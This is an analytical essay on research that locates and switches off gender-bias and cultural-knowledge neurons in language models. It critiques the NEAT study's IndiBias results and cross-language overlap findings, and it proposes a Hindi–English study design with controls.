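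In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) found gender-bias neurons using English biographies, then tested the altered model on sentence pairs from IndiBias. The model's preference for stereotypes almost disappeared, but it also lost much of its ability to use the right gender for a person when the text stated that person's gender.

### How NEAT ranks neurons

The model was GPT-2 large, an English model with 36 layers and 184,320 feed-forward neurons. The procedure has five steps:

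1. Take 2,000 sentences from Bias in Bios about people in stereotypically male professions and 2,000 about people in stereotypically female ones. Kavuri and colleagues sorted the professions by hand.
2. Run each sentence through the model and average the final-layer vectors over its tokens. Then average over the 2,000 sentences in each set, which gives one "concept vector" for each stereotype.
3. Feed the male vector into the first layer as if it were the embedding of a single word.
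4. Set one neuron's output vector to zero. Apply the final word matrix directly to that layer's output, with and without the neuron, and record the change in the log-probability of certain gendered words.
5. Add up the sizes of the changes for the male words and subtract the total for the female words.

The score of neuron $k$ is therefore

$$E_k = \sum_{t \in T_{\text{male}}} |\Delta_k \log p(t)| \;-\; \sum_{t \in T_{\text{female}}} |\Delta_k \log p(t)|$$

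The male list $T_{\text{male}}$ includes "he", "father" and "king", and the female list includes "she", "mother" and "queen". Suppose each list has three words, and switching off a neuron changes the log-probability of each male word by 0.5 and each female word by 0.1. The neuron's score is then 3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.2. The neurons with the highest scores are the "male" neurons. To find the "female" ones, the researchers feed in the female vector and swap the two lists.

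The main advantage of using one averaged vector is speed, because it needs only one test per neuron. Testing every neuron separately on 2,000 sentences would take about 369 million runs. But gradient methods also avoid most of those runs, and they use real sentences.

The shortcuts affect which neurons the method finds. Step 4 leaves out everything the later layers would do with a neuron's output, which for a neuron in layer 5 means 31 layers. This favours neurons that write gendered words directly over neurons that connect a job with a gender. The word lists have the same effect, because words like "father" and "queen" are gendered by definition. The biographies probably do too. Most of the nurses are women, so unless the researchers removed the pronouns, which they don't mention doing, the female vector is partly an average of sentences that contain "she" and "her".

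As in BiasScore, the absolute values also hide whether a neuron makes "he" more likely or less likely.

### Balanced scores and lost gender

Kavuri and colleagues counted how often the model gave the stereotypical sentence a higher probability in 561 IndiBias sentence pairs, with 50% as the ideal. They also gave the model biographies from Bias in Bios and checked whether masculine or feminine words were more likely to come next.

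| Neurons switched off | Stereotype preferred (IndiBias) | Accuracy on men (Bias in Bios) | Accuracy on women (Bias in Bios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.3% | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male | 55.4% | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 3 male | 56.0% | 11.9% | 99.1% |
| 11 male | 50.3% | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female | 57.0% | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 3 female | 52.4% | 96.2% | 4.3% |
| 11 female | 50.1% | 96.5% | 2.9% |
| 1 male and 1 female | 50.6% | not reported | not reported |

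With 11 male neurons turned off, the stereotype score is nearly perfect, but the model expects feminine words after 95% of the biographies of men. The original model's accuracy was over 95% for both genders, which suggests that most biographies state the person's gender or make it obvious, so the edit damaged the model's ability to use that information. Turning off a single female neuron cut accuracy on women from 95.1% to 13.9%.

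These results are compatible because the stereotype score doesn't distinguish an unbiased model from one that always prefers the same gender. For example, a test might have 100 pairs of sentences that are identical except that one is about a woman and the other is about a man. Half the pairs involve a stereotype about women, and half involve one about men.

| Imaginary model | Stereotypes about women preferred | Stereotypes about men preferred | Score |
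|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately stereotyped | 31 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 62% |
| No preference | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| Usually prefers the sentence about a woman | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% |
| Usually prefers the sentence about a man | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50% |

The last two models have perfect scores even though they are badly skewed. NEAT's results fit this pattern: removing male neurons and removing female neurons pushed the model in opposite directions on the biographies, but both brought the IndiBias score to about 50%. The published counts can't confirm the explanation because they combine stereotypes about women with stereotypes about men, though separating them would take only a few minutes with the original data.

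Switching off one neuron of each kind might do less harm, or the two kinds of harm might only cancel out. Measuring the probabilities of "he" and "she" separately would show which had happened.

In the main text, Kavuri and colleagues describe the balanced IndiBias score as a sign that the bias has been neutralised, but they acknowledge in an appendix that such neurons do more than store bias, and that removing them disrupts the model's ability to resolve pronouns. Veloso and Schütze found similar entanglement in larger models.

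A score near 50% can also mean that a model never learned the stereotype. *AmchiBias* (2026) tests stereotypes about groups in the Indian state of Goa, using 313 sentence pairs in English and Konkani, a local language. It attributes some models' results to a lack of knowledge about Goa in their training data, and it reports a separate language modelling score to check whether the models can process Konkani at all. Its gender results are too noisy to help here. The Konkani gender scores range from 16.7% to 75.0% across five models, and all are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests there are only about a dozen gender pairs.

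### How Indian was the test?

Kavuri and colleagues present this experiment as a bias analysis for the Indian context, but little of it was specific to India. They identified the neurons using Bias in Bios, a collection of English web biographies chosen without regard to country. The IndiBias gender pairs are adapted from the American CrowS-Pairs. For example, "My mom spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving" became "My mom spent all day cooking for Diwali's festivities", but the pair still compares "mom" with "dad". GPT-2 is an English model, so the experiment didn't test the method in Hindi.

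More than half of the 561 IndiBias pairs used in NEAT were probably not about gender. Sahoo and colleagues included only about 247 gender pairs in IndiBias, so even if NEAT used all of them, they would make up only 44% of its pairs. Kavuri and colleagues don't give a breakdown or explain why they used 561 of the 800 published pairs.

This makes the main result harder to explain. With 11 male neurons off, the model preferred the stereotype in 282 pairs instead of 344, a net drop of 62. If the whole drop came from the 247 gender pairs, the gender score fell by 25 points, so it must have started at 75% to end at 50%, which means no preference. But the highest English gender score among the eight models in the IndiBias paper was 58.8%, and a 25-point fall from there would have left GPT-2 with a strong preference for anti-stereotypes. If the drop didn't all come from gender pairs, the edit must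 have changed many answers about caste, religion, age or income, which a precise edit to gender neurons should mostly leave unchanged.

Chance can't easily explain the fall, because the standard error for 561 independent pairs is only about 2.1 percentage points. But the small differences between settings mean very little. A score of 50.3% has a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 54%, which includes the 52.2% the model scored with five male neurons turned off. Kavuri and colleagues call the setting with one male and one female neuron the most balanced, although their table has two scores closer to 50%.

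Kavuri and colleagues report no test of general ability for these edits and no comparison with random neurons. Their hate-speech experiment gives some reason to worry that such edits do broader damage. After they switched off the ten neurons their method ranked highest for hate, the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences was 0.0005%, about a quarter of what a model would get by giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability. The last word of a hateful sentence may be ordinary, so the model may have lost much more than hate speech, although they treat the result as proof that the neurons represent hate speech. The gender score is safer in one respect, because subtracting one word list from the other excludes neurons that affect all words equally.

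The reporting also has gaps. The paper describes a test of 400 biographies, but accuracy on women changes in steps as small as 0.02 points, which would require more than 3,000 women. In the appendix, switching off clusters of neurons lowers the average accuracy across men and women to as little as 13.3%. A model that couldn't distinguish men from women would average 50% on a choice between two answers, so the scoring may differ from the description. The losses in the main table are still too large and consistent to ignore.

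### Do languages share bias neurons?

Few studies look for bias neurons in other languages. The Fairness Pruning tests on Salamandra-2B included Spanish, but the only evidence on gender was one continuation that changed. Gamboa and colleagues covered English, Chinese, German and Filipino, and they believe their study is the first to apply these methods to bias in multilingual models. No comparable study of Hindi seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

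Gamboa and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each language and compared the top 500 on each list. English and Chinese shared 30.6% of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20.6% in Gemma-3-4B and 16.8% in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Chinese and Filipino shared 12% in Llama and 6.6% in Olmo. Most of the neurons on each list were different, but the overlap was far above chance, since two random lists of 500 from Llama's 458,000 neurons would share about half a neuron on average. The researchers suggest that models handle bias more similarly in languages with plenty of training text.

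The Filipino figures are weak evidence for that explanation. The Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexual orientation, while the other languages had up to seven kinds of bias. Since neurons also differ between kinds of bias, some of the low overlap with Filipino is probably due to this difference in subject matter. The study also lacks a comparison within one language, such as between two random halves of the English data. The 30.6% overlap between English and Chinese would be high if those halves shared only 40% of their top neurons, but low if they shared 90%.

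Low overlap between the English and Chinese neurons doesn't rule out a shared association between women and sensitivity. Most of the neurons were in the last two layers of Llama, which produce its output words, and the words for "women" in English and Chinese are different tokens. The model could use the same association in its middle layers for both languages and then express it through different neurons in each.

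Researchers also can't tell from the overlap between two languages' neuron lists whether an edit made in one language will work in the other. The lists could share only 20% of their neurons, but those could produce nearly all the bias. Testing this requires switching off the neurons found in English and measuring the model's bias in Chinese, which Gamboa and colleagues don't report doing.

Grammar provides more evidence of sharing. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) examined 14 grammatical categories in 43 languages. They trained probes to predict each category from the final-layer vectors of three multilingual models and picked the 50 most informative vector entries for each language. By "neuron" they mean one of these entries, not a feed-forward neuron. In the smaller models, whose vectors have 768 entries, two random lists of 50 would share about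 three.

Among the 378 language pairs compared for grammatical gender, the overlap in neurons was statistically significant in 15% of pairs in multilingual BERT, 32% in XLM-R-base and 19% in XLM-R-large. For grammatical number (singular or plural), the figures were 40%, 51% and 74%. Related languages shared more neurons, as did languages with more training text. Categories with more possible values tended to overlap less, which may partly explain the lower figures for gender, because some languages have two genders and others three.

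Because this result comes from a probe, it shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) provides stronger evidence of sharing because it measures neurons' effects. It found that models that generate text from left to right share neurons for grammatical agreement across languages. Neither study covers stereotypes. A Spanish model has to represent *mesa* ("table") as a feminine noun, which has nothing to do with beliefs about women.

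In Spanish or Hindi, a neuron that distinguishes masculine from feminine may contribute to stereotypes, but also to factual gender and grammatical agreement. Ablating it could make the model write ungrammatical sentences and confuse sisters with brothers. English tests would miss most of this damage, because English has little gender agreement.

### Neurons for cultural knowledge

A stereotype from one country may also depend on what a model knows about that country. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons behind such knowledge in six models. They used multiple-choice questions from the BLEnD dataset about everyday life in 16 countries. They found the neurons using questions on food, work and sport, then tested them using questions on education, family and holidays.

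Each neuron's score was its activation times its gradient. Two controls removed neurons that had high scores for other reasons. The first repeated the test with only the answer options, without the questions, to identify neurons that help with the format. The second used short reading exercises whose answers were country names, to identify neurons that merely respond to words like "Mexico". Researchers looking for gender neurons could adapt the second control by using exercises that require the model to repeat "she" or "he" from a text.

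The selected neurons made up less than 1% of the total. The table compares switching them off with switching off equally many random neurons.

| Model | Neurons off | BLEnD | CulturalBench | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | none | 64.2% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| | cultural | 37.9% | 62.0% | 75.1% |
| | random | 63.6% | 77.3% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 60.2% | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| | cultural | 32.2% | 36.9% | 52.0% |
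| | random | 57.8% | 67.3% | 72.8% |

Ablating the neurons lowered Gemma's scores much more on cultural questions than on common-sense questions. In Llama, common-sense scores also fell by nearly 25 points, so Yamamoto and colleagues' conclusion that general abilities remain largely intact doesn't hold for every model.

The researchers also found neurons linked to individual countries, and their effects extended to related cultures. Switching off the Mexican neurons did the most damage to answers about Mexico and, on average, the second most to answers about Spain. The country neurons seem to hold pieces of knowledge rather than act as a general switch. The top neuron for Iran helped with only 38% of the Iranian questions examined. A local gender stereotype could also be spread across many neurons, in which case a list of ten would be too short.

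Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, ran the kind of cross-test that gender research lacks. They showed three models pictures from 25 cultural groups and asked questions about them, all in English. They used about half of the 10,374 questions to find neurons and the rest for testing. Their score, ConAct, is the share of tokens on which a neuron fires for its most active culture minus the share for its second most active. A neuron that fires on 30% of tokens for Brazil and 22% for Ireland, its next highest, scores 0.08 for Brazil and can't count as a neuron for any other culture.

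For each culture, they switched off the top 1% of neurons and measured the change in accuracy on questions about that culture and about the others:

| Model | Same culture | Other cultures | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.52 points | −0.64 | −0.19 |
| Pangea-7B | −4.33 | −0.72 | +1.02 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.39 | −0.63 | −0.50 |

The first two models clearly have neurons that matter more for one culture than for others, but the effect is small in the third. Many of the groups had only 100 to 200 test questions, so a drop of 5.5 points often amounts to fewer than ten answers. The averages over 25 groups are more reliable than the result for any one group.

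These are studies of knowledge, so they don't show that stereotypes about women have their own neurons in each culture. But they suggest that removing what a model knows about India would probably also lower its score on Indian stereotypes. If a study tested only the stereotypes, the lower score would look like less bias.

Language and culture also need separate tests. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about the United States and other countries, in both English and the local language. On questions about China, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70 in English and 76 in Chinese. On questions about the United States, it scored 83 in English and 82 in Chinese. Averaged over eight models, using the local language raised scores by 8.8 points for China and 15.7 for Indonesia, but lowered them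 by about one point for Iran. When the language matched the culture, a larger share of the strongly activated neurons was specific to that language. This is only a correlation, but it means that Indian stereotypes may involve different neurons in English than in Hindi.

### A design for a sound study

The following design uses Hindi and English, but it would work for any pair of languages that one model handles well.

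1. Write four sets of items: American stereotypes in English, Indian stereotypes in English, and both again in Hindi. Have people from the culture concerned validate them. Tomar and colleagues provide question-answering items in Hindi, English and six other languages that could serve as an additional test.
2. Match each stereotype with a sentence about factual gender. In Hindi, verb endings can take the place of pronouns. After *behen bazaar* ("sister ... market"), the model should prefer *gayi*, the feminine form of "went", to the masculine *gaya*. After *nurse bazaar*, it has no factual reason to prefer either.
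3. Before changing anything, check that the model understands each language and prefers the stereotypes. There is no point in removing a stereotype that the model doesn't have.
4. Using half of each set, rank the neurons by their signed effect on the stereotype minus their effect on factual gender. Use attribution patching for a shortlist, then switch off each neuron on it separately. Do this twice, with different items each time, to see how much two lists from the same data overlap.
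5. Compare the neurons found with American stereotypes in English to those found with Indian stereotypes in Hindi. The lists for the two mixed sets show whether a difference comes from the language or the culture.
6. Switch off equal numbers from each list, such as 10, 50 and 200, then only the neurons that the lists share. Repeat with at least 19 sets of random neurons from the same layers with similar average activations.
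7. Test every version of the model on the unused half of all four sets. Report stereotypes about women and men separately, along with the probabilities of masculine, feminine and neutral answers. You and colleagues' three categories are a useful model here.
8. Test factual gender, reading comprehension and general knowledge in both languages, and everyday knowledge about India and the United States. In Hindi, also check grammatical agreement with objects, since a table or a chair has no social stereotype to remove.

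The most important comparison is between the two lists on the Hindi items about India. Suppose the local neurons reduce the average stereotypical log-odds by 0.6 and the English ones reduce them by 0.2. Then a third of the effect carries over. Other results would have different explanations:

| Result on Indian stereotypes in Hindi | Other tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists reduce them equally | Little damage | The model uses largely the same neurons |
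| Only the local list reduces them | Little damage | The search needs local data |
| Either list reduces them | Factual gender also falls | The edit removed gender in general |
| Either list reduces them | Knowledge about India also falls | The edit removed knowledge of the culture |
| Neither list beats random neurons | Any | The search failed, or the stereotype is too widely spread |

About 1,000 test items per set would be enough to detect moderate effects. If an ablation changes the answers to 20% of them, the standard error of the net change is at most about $\sqrt{0.2/1000}$, or 1.4 percentage points, provided the items are independent. Items about the same few jobs wouldn't be independent, so each set should cover at least 100 different jobs, traits and situations.
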